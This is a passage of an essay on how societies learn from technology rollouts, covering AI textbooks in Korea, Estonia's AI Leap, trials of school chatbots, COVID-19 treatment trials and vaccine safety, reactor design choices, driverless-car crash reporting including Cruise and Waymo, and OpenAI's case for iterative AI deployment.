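In March 2025, South Korean schools began using AI textbooks, digital books that tracked each pupil's progress and adjusted the material to suit. According to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea*, they covered mathematics, English and computing, starting with grades 3 and 4 and the first years of lower and upper secondary school. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government hoped they would help weaker pupils and make families less dependent on expensive private tutors. It originally meant to make them compulsory.

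The programme was expensive and hurried. Rest of World reports that the government spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million), including on equipment and teacher training, and that publishers invested around 800 billion won. Kang Kyung-sook, a member of parliament who opposed the programme, pointed out that a printed textbook takes 18 months to develop, nine to review for mistakes and six to prepare for use, whereas the AI textbooks took 12, three and three.

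Many people had asked the government to slow down. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education* reports that 56,505 people signed a parents' petition in May and June 2024 opposing the textbooks and calling for scientific studies of their effects. Regional education leaders also wanted a slower pace, and the ministry dropped some subjects and postponed others until 2027. In a teachers' union survey that December, 98.5% of 2,626 teachers said their training had been inadequate. The union had sued the education minister over the programme a month earlier, so critics of the programme may have been more likely to respond. In January 2025 the government gave way and made the first year a voluntary trial.

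About 37% of schools used the textbooks in the first semester. Teachers, parents and pupils complained of factual errors, technical faults, privacy risks and extra work, though one primary teacher told Rest of World that the books saved time and helped struggling pupils. In August, after one semester, parliament revoked their official textbook status, and the share of schools using them dropped to 19%. The drop is weak evidence about how well the books worked, because head teachers now also had to find the money for them.

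Adoption also followed party politics, much as the spread of American state laws now does. In Daegu, a conservative city where Yoon had won 75% of the vote, 98% of schools used an AI textbook in at least one subject. In more liberal Sejong, only 8% did. Schools made most of these choices around the time of the launch, before anyone could have seen how the books affected pupils. Comparing the two cities' test scores afterwards wouldn't have isolated that effect, since Daegu and Sejong differ in many other ways.

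Neither Rest of World nor the Friedrich Naumann Foundation mentions any test of whether pupils had learned more or less by the time parliament acted. Ko Min-jung, an opposition politician, had wanted pilot projects first and accused the government of blocking them.

Korea had more than enough schools for a good test of AI textbooks. About 4,000 schools (37%) took part. If the ministry had randomly chosen half of them to start in March and the rest to start a year later, each group would have had about 2,000 schools, eight times the number needed to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, even without earlier test scores. The ministry might also have compared products, since about a dozen publishers were involved. Instead, Korea found out within five months that the rollout had gone badly, but learned little about whether AI textbooks help children learn.

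A second attempt may now be harder. Park (2026) reports in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* that several of the publishers have laid off developers. One of them, Visang Education, spent 37% less on research in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, although its sales and profits rose. Firms that lost money on a product because a government changed its mind will probably want firmer guarantees next time, and a government that gives them will find it harder to stop.

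### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's programme, AI Leap, also covered the whole country from the start, but it was much smaller and reached teachers before students. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, the programme's first year included all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 4,900 teachers and 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, on a budget of €4 million. Teachers received premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from August 2025. In late January 2026, students received a special app that OpenAI had built with researchers at the University of Tartu.

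The app is based on ChatGPT but tries to make students do the thinking. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ChatGPT would write the essay. The developers keep testing the app against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it helps students plan and whether it prompts them to find their own mistakes.

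Some of the caution was unplanned. Students were originally due to start on 1 September 2025, according to the announcement in Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), but Estonian law gave schools no basis for using AI applications in lessons until an amendment passed in December. Between October and December, about 900 students tested the app, and they reportedly liked being asked questions. A test like this can reveal confusing instructions or inappropriate replies before a national release, but it is too short to show whether students learn more over a year.

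### How can everyone have the app and still be in a trial?

The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are studying that longer question in a randomised trial. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* says the trial will last 12 months and include roughly 20,000 students, about as many as the whole programme. A trial needs a comparison group, and national coverage seems at first to leave no students for one.

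There are several ways around this. A ministry can choose by lottery which schools start first, as Korea could have done. It can also give everyone an app and randomly vary how it behaves, so that some students get hints and others get full explanations. Or it can leave the app open to everyone and randomly choose some classes for extra training or reminders. If those classes use the app more and their results improve more, the app is probably responsible, unless the training helped in some other way.

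Drawing lots for when each school gets the app shows what the app adds, but only until the last schools join, and Estonia released its app to all students at about the same time. Varying the app's behaviour can go on indefinitely and shows which version is better, though all the versions could be worse than no app. No design based on access to this app can easily show what school would be like without AI, because between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial chatbots for schoolwork, and those without the app would presumably have continued.

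Low use also makes the app's effects hard to detect. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated their accounts and just under half of them used the app each week, or about one in five students overall. Suppose a lottery had given the app to 10,000 students and withheld it from another 10,000. That trial could reliably detect an average difference of about 0.04 SD between the groups. If the app affected only weekly users, they would have to gain or lose about 0.2 SD to produce that difference, which is a large effect for an educational programme. Assigning the app to whole schools rather than individual students would make a small effect even harder to detect, though adjusting for earlier test scores would help.

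### What Estonia has learned so far

The trial's results were due in late 2026, but OpenAI's November report on its work with governments, *Responsible AI in Education*, contained no measurements of learning. According to a Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), the report instead included a survey of Estonian teachers. Of the 828 who answered, 794 used AI in their work, and 723 estimated how much time it saved them, with an average of 1.8 hours a week. Teachers who like AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

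Users rated the students' app poorly, giving it 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction and a "net promoter score" of −27.5, which is the percentage of people who would eagerly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unlikely to. Only 182 people rated it, so the scores may not represent most users. The scores are also hard to interpret, because people may dislike the app for being clumsy or because it is designed not to do students' homework. OpenAI itself wrote that activated accounts, heavy use and satisfaction are no evidence of learning, and it advised governments to commission independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto.

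Estonia's trial falls somewhat short of that advice. OpenAI supplies the app and the tools for measuring its effects, and the University of Tartu helped to design the app and is now helping to test it. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the measurement tools, which include software that grades students' conversations with the app for signs such as persistence and correcting errors. Students who don't use the app have no conversations to grade, so any comparison between them and users has to rest on the trial's standardised tests. Researchers with a stake in a product can still run an honest trial, but outsiders will find the results easier to trust if the analysis was fixed in advance and they can check the data.

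The AI Leap Foundation also commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. According to AI Leap, the experts identified 12 risks after examining documents and interviewing people involved in the programme. Some concern learning, such as weaker relationships between teachers and students or less reliable assessment. Others arise from depending on one foreign supplier, which could raise prices or have an outage that disrupts lessons across the country. The experts also warned that schools may lack the means and control to meet their legal duties towards students.

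This work began on 22 January 2026, around the time students got the app, and ended on 30 June. It could therefore improve the programme but came too late to inform the decision to release the app. It describes possible harms but does not measure whether any have happened. A list like this is most useful if someone then turns each risk into something schools can count, such as suspected cheating cases or hours of lost service.

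Meanwhile, AI Leap has grown. The 2025 plan provided for another 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers in 2026, including vocational schools, and Eurydice reported in November 2026 that this expansion was under way. The programme expands in steps, but they follow a calendar rather than the trial's findings about learning, so in that respect it isn't staged deployment.

There is a reasonable case for going ahead anyway. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, said in *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) that every vocational school he knew of wanted to join, and that younger pupils were already using AI on a massive scale. If the alternative is that pupils use commercial chatbots without guidance, waiting also has risks. But the case depends on the app being better for learning than those chatbots, which the trial was supposed to test.

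Every school was given the same app, but their experiences have differed. A participant in the programme visited five schools between February and April 2026 and interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers for an article in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026). The most surprising finding was how much the schools differed, and in some of them people didn't even know how to create an account. Five schools are too few to represent a country, but differences like these could be informative if the trial records them, since little can be learned about the app's effects from schools where hardly anyone logs on.

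### American districts decide for themselves

The United States comes closest to having a thousand separate trials of school AI policy. A survey respondent quoted by Mak said that one state's education department had an AI toolkit but that "policies are all local". Charleston County, a South Carolina district with nearly 50,000 students, spent two years developing a policy under which students should ask whether a tool is safe, ethical and effective, according to Tech Policy Press. Chicago published a guidebook and began blocking unapproved AI products on its network, Stateline reports. Education Week (2026) found that many other districts have no policy on which kinds of AI tools students and teachers may use.

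Without a policy, it is also harder to learn from AI use afterwards. If pupils in one class use whatever chatbot they like, the district may not know which product they used, let alone how they used it. In California, a brief by the research centre PACE, based on interviews with districts, found that individuals' use of AI often outpaces any coordinated policy or support. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that districts are choosing which tools to buy for millions of students with "almost no infrastructure to evaluate whether any of it is working".

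MIT Teaching Systems Lab (2025) suggests that school leaders treat their rules as experiments by writing a policy for one year at a time, asking pupils, parents and teachers for feedback, and changing course if they see a better way. This is sensible advice, and it makes mistakes easier to undo, as Collingridge would have wanted. However, feedback mostly reveals problems that people can see. A pupil can tell a school that a chatbot was confusing, but usually can't tell whether they would have learned more without it. Charleston's district has enough students to test whether a tool is effective. It could let a random selection of them use the tool for a term and compare their results with everyone else's.

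Some kinds of failure come to light without any such comparison, as happened in Los Angeles. In March 2024 the school district there launched "Ed", a chatbot meant to act as a personal assistant for each student, with lessons, reminders and information for parents. AllHere, a start-up, had a contract worth up to $6 million to build it, and had received about half of that when it laid off most of its staff in June. The district then switched the chatbot off. A former AllHere engineer told the news site The 74 that the system had shared students' personal data with outside companies unnecessarily, and in November federal prosecutors charged the company's founder with defrauding investors.

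These discoveries gave other districts reason to check a supplier's finances and data handling. They came within months because a company's collapse is hard to miss and a former employee was willing to talk to reporters. But Ed ran for only about three months, too short for annual tests to show its effect on learning. The public found out almost nothing about whether Ed could help children learn, as had happened with the district's iPads a decade earlier.

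Districts seem to know that they can't do this work alone. In George Mason University's *District Leaders Navigate AI Governance and Equity on Uneven Ground*, district leaders in Virginia complained that the state lacked a coherent strategy. One said that districts were "on the hook" for complying with the law after the state had encouraged them to use the tools. In NASBE's *How State Policy Can Help Teachers Use AI Well*, districts that adopted AI early say that states are best placed to vet products, negotiate prices and support research. A group of 16 Southern states has published a checklist for buying AI, and one of the group's leaders advises letting adults test a tool before students use it. Those tests can reveal wrong answers and privacy problems, but not how the tool affects a child who is still learning the subject.

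Winthrop argues in *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* that schools should adopt AI slowly at first and build on evidence from the field. A district can slow its own purchases but not its students' use of chatbots at home, and it has little control over when evidence from other districts arrives.

### Why PISA can't show what chatbots do

International tests now record chatbot use too. In PISA 2025, students who said they used AI chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points (roughly 0.2 standard deviations) lower in science than those who said they didn't. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* notes that Andreas Schleicher, who directs education at the OECD, which runs PISA, said this doesn't show that chatbots caused the difference.

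Such a gap could arise even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose half of all students are strong at science and average 530 points, while the other half average 450. If 75% of the weaker students and 50% of the stronger ones use chatbots for schoolwork, weaker students make up 60% of users but only a third of non-users. Users then average 482 points and non-users about 503, a 21-point gap that comes entirely from who chooses to use a chatbot.

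Real harm could also produce the gap, as could a mixture of the two. Adjusting for family income would remove some of the confounding, but PISA tests different students each time, so researchers can't check how students were doing before they started using chatbots.

The same caution applies to a 2026 survey by ThinkYoung, a research organisation, of 5,000 students in ten European countries. It found that 79% had used AI for homework but only 47% had been shown how. Among students without a teacher's guidance, 36% got AI to do the assignment for them, twice the share among those with guidance. Guidance may explain the difference, or teachers who give it may also set assignments that are harder to hand over to a chatbot.

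### What controlled trials found

Few studies avoid these problems by using a lottery or an equally convincing method. According to the Stanford SCALE Initiative, a recent review found more than 800 papers on AI in education but only 20 high-quality studies of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested a tool for students in American schools, and most measured people's short-term performance on a task.

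The best-known school trial, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), involved nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised problems and took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group had a "tutor" version of the chatbot. The tutor used the same AI model but was instructed to give hints rather than full answers, and teachers supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.

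Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those who had only books, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had only books, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as the books group. Many students with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for answers, and they didn't realise afterwards that they had learned less. A school that judged the ordinary chatbot by homework marks or student surveys would have thought it was working.

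Other trials have found benefits. At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught physics to 194 students, each of whom learned partly from an AI tutor at home and partly in class. Students typically gained more than twice as much from the tutor's lesson as from the class, in less time, although the tests came straight afterwards. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's "study mode", which guides students through problems step by step, with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Two groups used versions of study mode, while a third used Google and YouTube with AI summaries switched off. Students using study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into their study time.

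OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, and the trial was small. If its three groups were about equal in size, it could reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or larger. The neuroscience result therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The microeconomics result may overstate the benefit, because a modest effect is usually statistically significant in a small trial only when it is overestimated.

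These findings are less contradictory than they look, because the tools differed. In the Turkish trial, the same model did harm with one set of instructions and no detectable harm with another. The trial does not isolate the effect of giving hints instead of answers, however, because teachers had also given the tutor the solutions, while the ordinary chatbot got the problems wrong about half the time.

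The studies also compared AI tutors with different alternatives. A tutor can help students learn more than an evening of searching the web would, but less than working through textbook problems. The Harvard study used a stronger comparison, an active-learning class with experienced teachers, but the tutor's designers had written it for those lessons.

How long students study may matter as much as how well an AI tutor teaches. OpenAI's sessions lasted a nominal 40 minutes, but in an ordinary course, students can use a tutor to finish sooner. If students with a tutor learn 20% more per hour but study 30% less, they learn 16% less overall (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). A trial with fixed study sessions would then correctly find a benefit, while a trial over a whole term would correctly find a harm.

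A school can best predict the effects of AI from a trial that resembles its own use, usually a whole term of ordinary homework followed by a test without AI. Such trials take longer, and the products change in the meantime. The Turkish trial used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and current models rarely make the mistakes in school mathematics that GPT-4 made. More accurate answers wouldn't necessarily remove the harm, because a student who copies a correct solution may learn no more than one who copies a wrong one. Findings about how students use a tool will probably stay useful longer than findings about a particular product.

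This lesson came quickly by the standards of school technology. Bastani and colleagues released a first version of their paper in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the first large laptop trial in Peru took about three years. The lesson came from a planned comparison by one group of researchers at one school, not from the thousands of schools that adopted chatbots on their own. Estonia's app and OpenAI's study mode follow the same principle as the tutor in Turkey, although their designers may have reached it independently. But ordinary chatbots that give full answers are still free and easy to find. Chicago can block unapproved tools on its own network, but students can still use them at home.

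## What do medicines, reactors and driverless cars show?

Schools rarely have to report how a new product worked out, but doctors, reactor operators and driverless-car companies often do, at least when something goes badly wrong. Their experience shows when combining results from many places helps, and how a lesson can still get lost afterwards.

### One large trial or hundreds of small ones

In early 2020, hospitals were treating COVID-19 with drugs that nobody had properly tested against it, and researchers around the world began setting up trials, most of them small. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* examined 251 randomised trials with reported results. The median trial had 101 patients, and 89% of the trials each took place in a single country.

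Britain concentrated on one trial, RECOVERY. Its organisers in Oxford gave 176 hospitals the same protocol and compared several treatments at once. According to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, the hospitals randomised 11,303 patients between 19 March and 8 June 2020. Of these, 2,104 were assigned dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and 4,321 were assigned usual care alone. The organisers announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined.

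*Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that the drug reduced deaths within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%. The benefit was much larger for the sickest patients, those on mechanical ventilators. Of these, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it, so it saved about one life for every eight ventilated patients treated. Patients who didn't need oxygen got no benefit, and slightly more of them died with the drug than without it (17.8% against 14%), though this could have been chance.

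An overall fall of 2.8 percentage points is valuable but hard to detect. A trial with 50 patients in each group would have about a 6% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, researchers would need about 3,700 patients in each group, which would take 73 trials of the median size. Detecting even the much larger effect on ventilated patients would take about 240 in each group.

Small trials could therefore easily mislead. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* notes that six other randomised trials of steroids found no difference in deaths. A simple count would have been six to one against steroids. An analysis combining the trials did find a benefit, but that result depended heavily on RECOVERY's patients.

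In 2021, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed COVID-19 treatment trials from around the world and judged that only about 5% of trial arms, the groups assigned to a particular treatment, were both randomised and large enough to be informative. There may still have been enough patients. Sacks and North (2021) found that many American trials were individually too small to reliably detect a given reduction in deaths, but that combining the trials of each class of treatment into one would have given it more than 98% power to detect the same reduction.

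RECOVERY had centralised rules but relied on ordinary doctors at many hospitals to enrol patients, so a mistake in the shared protocol would affect every site. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* points out that RECOVERY had no placebo and grouped patients on very different amounts of oxygen. The missing placebo probably mattered little, because the trial measured deaths, which doctors are unlikely to misjudge. But other researchers stopped their steroid trials once RECOVERY had reported, so an error might have taken a long time to find.

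### Rare clots after a COVID-19 vaccine

RECOVERY's organisers knew which outcome they wanted to measure, but when European countries began using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021, nobody knew that it could cause an unusual kind of blood clot. On 7 March, Austria stopped using one batch after one recipient died and another fell ill. Denmark and Norway paused all use of the vaccine on 11 March. Germany did the same four days later, when its vaccine regulator had counted seven cases of clots in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, compared with the one or so it would have expected.

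Small countries could notice the problem because the illness was distinctive. Patients had clots in unusual places, such as the brain or abdomen, and a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Norwegian doctors saw five such patients among about 130,000 people vaccinated.

But one country's cases weren't enough to establish the cause. Austria had suspected a bad batch. On 18 March, the European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reported no evidence of a problem with particular batches or factories. It also reported no increase in the overall risk of clots, but a possible link between the vaccine and very rare clots that came with low platelets. Regulators would have missed this possible link if their database had recorded only "blood clot".

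National authorities sent their reports to a shared European database. By 22 March it held 62 cases of clots in the brain's veins and 24 in the abdomen's, 18 of them fatal, according to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*. About 25 million people had received the vaccine in the countries that supplied most of the reports. The agency brought in outside specialists on 29 March, according to its *COVID-19 vaccine safety update VAXZEVRIA* (2021). On 7 April, a month after Austria's first action, it concluded that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect and that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks.

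The pooled figures show about one reported case in 290,000 people, compared with one in 26,000 in Norway. At the pooled rate, Norway would have had about half a case on average, with about a one in 10,000 chance of five or more. Norwegian doctors may have been more alert, and doctors elsewhere had probably missed or not yet reported some cases. Norway had also given the vaccine mainly to health workers, who were younger than most recipients elsewhere, and younger people seem to have been at higher risk. Pooling helped establish that the danger was real, but the pooled average was a poor guide to the risk for a particular group.

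Countries then made different decisions from much the same evidence. Germany mostly restricted the vaccine to people over 60, Britain offered adults under 30 an alternative, and Denmark stopped using it. They could all have learned the same thing about the risk and still had good reason to act differently. Suppose the vaccine causes one serious clot per 100,000 young adults. Withholding it might lead to five extra intensive care admissions per 100,000 in a country where infections are common and there is no other vaccine, but only 0.2 in a country where infections are rare and another vaccine is about to arrive. The first country should keep using the vaccine and the second should stop. Denmark had few infections at the time and expected other vaccines, while Britain's campaign relied heavily on AstraZeneca's. Hayek's case for local decisions applies here, because each government knew things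 about its own epidemic that a single European rule would not have reflected.

### Varied reactors and identical ones

A country can change vaccines within weeks, but it has to live with a reactor for decades, so it has to decide early whether to build one reactor design repeatedly or try several. Builders and operators improve through practice if they repeat one design, but they can find out which design is best only by trying several. David and Rothwell (1996) modelled this trade-off in *Standardization, diversity and learning*.

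As a simplified example, suppose a country needs 12 reactors and can choose between two designs. Each design has an even chance of costing 80 or 120 per reactor, and the country can find out which only by building one. If it commits to one design, it can expect to pay 1,200. If it builds one of each and then ten more of whichever is cheaper, it can expect to pay 1,100, because there is a three-in-four chance that at least one design costs 80. Trying both is worthwhile if the extra engineering, licensing and training cost less than 100. If the country needs only four reactors, the expected saving falls to 20.

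Countries have rarely chosen variety for this reason. *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* applies David and Rothwell's analysis to the four sites where China had built or was building reactors by 2000. The reactors came from four vendors, from China, France, Canada and Russia, partly because of constraints on financing. Having separate buyers doesn't guarantee variety either. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear power reactors* (2011), the economist Robin Cowan argued that reactors cooled by ordinary water came to dominate the market largely because the US Navy had adopted them early for submarines. Other designs thought to be better arrived too late to compete.

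American reactors varied within that one broad type. Dozens of electricity companies bought them from four manufacturers and often had them customised. For a long time the companies learned little from each other. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the fault in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues a few months later that the same mistake at higher power could be disastrous, and asked for operators to be given new instructions. The company hadn't sent them out by 28 March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made the same mistake at almost full power, and about half the reactor's core melted.

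By the end of that year, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It collects reports of incidents from every American plant, works out which ones matter elsewhere, and sends inspectors to check whether plants have acted on them. The companies had a strong reason to pay for this, since another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. A reactor operator therefore gains from warning other operators, unlike the districts in the free-riding models.

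American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. The institute probably contributed, but so did stricter regulation and the sale of weaker plants to more experienced operators. The institute also missed some problems. In 1991, inspectors in France found a leaking crack in one of the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor. EDF, the state-controlled company that runs all of France's reactors, checked the others for similar cracks and began replacing the lids. American companies knew about this but mostly relied on inspections. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid leaking through such cracks had eaten a hole through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water.

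France had learned that lesson sooner because it had a single operator and a few standard designs. The same arrangement made a later fault much more disruptive. In late 2021, EDF found corrosion cracks in emergency cooling pipes at one of its four newest reactors then in operation. It shut the other three within weeks, then found cracks in an older series. By the following May, 12 reactors were out of service for corrosion checks or repairs. Routine maintenance had closed many others, and at times that summer more than half of France's 56 reactors were idle. Nuclear output fell by 23% in 2022, while Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe.

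Nobody was hurt, and once EDF had found one crack it knew where to look for others. The small amount of variety in the fleet also helped investigators. The 32 reactors of the oldest series were barely affected, which suggested that the layout of the pipes was a main cause.

Variety in design changes the size of failures more than the average loss. Suppose every reactor design has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that shuts all reactors of that design. A country with one design then has a 5% chance of losing its whole fleet. With four designs in equal numbers and independent flaws, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing everything falls to one in 160,000. The chance of losing at least a quarter of the fleet rises to about 19%. A country with four designs should therefore expect more frequent problems, but it will usually have enough working reactors left to cope with them.

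### A national register of crashes

The successes so far share several features besides a central database. RECOVERY's hospitals and Europe's vaccine monitors recorded a well-defined outcome, so someone could add up the cases. RECOVERY's organisers, the European regulator and the American reactor institute were also responsible for reaching a conclusion, and the people who could act on it were already paying attention. Driverless car companies seem well placed to learn in the same way, since their cars record their own journeys and a company can correct its whole fleet with a software update.

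Before 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had limited and inconsistent sources of timely crash reports, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In June 2021, it ordered named companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver-assistance systems. The order now covers 106 companies, and NHTSA publishes the data every month.

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and does less than about $1,000 of damage, unless the crash meets one of the criteria for serious crashes. NHTSA expects these and other changes to cut the companies' paperwork from about 31,000 hours a year to 19,000. It says investigators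 had rarely learned anything useful from minor collisions, which is plausible after thousands of reports.

NHTSA also rejected requests to add near-misses and miles driven. Without mileage, nobody can tell from the register alone which company's cars are safer, because a company with twice as many crashes may have driven ten times as far. NHTSA replied that the register is meant to give early warning of defects, and that investigators can ask for mileage later. That is a reasonable use, but a register of crashes will miss dangerous driving that hasn't yet caused one.

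Companies can also leave things out of their reports. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, then moved again, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise gave the regulator a video of the whole incident the next day. But Cruise's written reports of 3 and 11 October did not mention the dragging, which the company first described on 3 November. Anyone who relied on the October reports alone would have missed the most alarming part of the crash.

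California's regulator acted first, withdrawing Cruise's permit to run driverless cars later that October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Newsday reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars a month after the crash. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to report to NHTSA every 90 days on its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations, including those that hadn't led to a citation. The reporting duties applied only to Cruise, and General Motors gave up its robotaxi business less than three months later.

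### Waymo and the school buses

The next case concerned violations without a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, stopped for a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists a media report as its only source and no reports from the manufacturer. NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

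Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses in Austin, Texas, where the buses carry cameras. The school district's drivers hadn't reported any problem with Waymo, and the district checked its footage only after hearing about the problem in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The footage showed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

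On 20 November the district demanded in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), that Waymo keep its cars off the road while buses were running. Waymo declined. Four days later the head of NHTSA's defects office cited the district's count in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), and asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at those times, fixed the software or planned a recall. On 2 December Waymo decided to issue a recall.

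This looks like a success for local detection and central action, though Waymo's own monitoring deserves some of the credit. A district with cameras provided evidence that the federal register wasn't designed to collect, and a national regulator used it to press for an answer. But according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had itself spotted an incident on 22 September. In October its engineers traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which classified the car as blocking the bus and needing to move out of its way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before the district sent its letter and faster than Utica's schools could have replaced their scanners.

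The update didn't end the violations. Austin's total had reached 24 by the middle of January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. In November, the district complained of five violations after Waymo's assurance on 5 November, but these are weaker evidence that the update failed than the district suggested. All five took place by 14 November, when some cars may still have been waiting for the update. The five later violations that brought the total from 19 to 24 are stronger evidence that the update didn't solve the problem. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, Austin would have expected about nine over roughly six school weeks. Even if the update had changed nothing, there would have been about a one-in-nine chance of seeing five or fewer, so there are too few violations to tell whether it helped at all.

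Waymo said the behaviour began with its August release, which reached most of its cars in mid-September, and it linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September onwards. The local records went back further. Austin's footage started in the first week of school in August, and Education Week reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Some cars had probably been passing buses for another reason, which the recall's update, aimed at the August change, might not fix.

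One such reason emerged on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. A software correction that stops the car from misjudging a bus can't help when a person gives it the wrong answer. Five non-Waymo vehicles also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators. Human drivers break this rule too, so a fair verdict on Waymo would compare how often each kind of driver does so per encounter with a bus.

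Pooling local reports helped bring about Waymo's recall, but it didn't ensure that the recall worked. The regulator needed the dates and circumstances of each violation as well as the total, and someone had to check whether these details fitted the company's explanation. The update also needed testing before anyone treated the matter as closed. Waymo and several districts could have staged encounters with buses under different conditions, including some where the car called for help. Austin could keep counting violations but had no power to make Waymo stop operating during school hours while they continued.

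On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later changes may have solved the problem, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car that passes a bus without cameras may never get a citation. The inquiry began a year after Waymo first assured Austin that it had updated the software to resolve the issue.

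## What has the release of AI systems revealed so far?

When Waymo's cars passed school buses on public roads, other people's cameras recorded them. Outsiders have no such record of most AI use. Usually only the user and the company that runs a chatbot can see a conversation, so what society learns from a release depends heavily on what the company looks for and what it tells others.

### OpenAI's case for releasing early

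OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) argues for iterative deployment by contrasting two views of how AI might come to match people at all intellectual work. If this happens in a sudden leap, developers can learn little about it from today's systems, and can only rehearse by treating weak models with more caution than they need. If it happens through gradually better systems, the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI now holds the second view. It expects early release to reveal misuse and faults that theory would miss, and to give society time to adapt. It accepts that a future model may be too risky for general release, and says it might then limit access to trusted users.

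OpenAI treats GPT-2, its 2019 language model, as an example of the older approach. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, and OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of malicious use. It released a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers had thought the fears overblown from the start.

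Miles Brundage, who helped plan that release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejects this account. He says the company released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, an approach it now calls iterative deployment. He worries that the retelling shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to delay a release, requiring them to first produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

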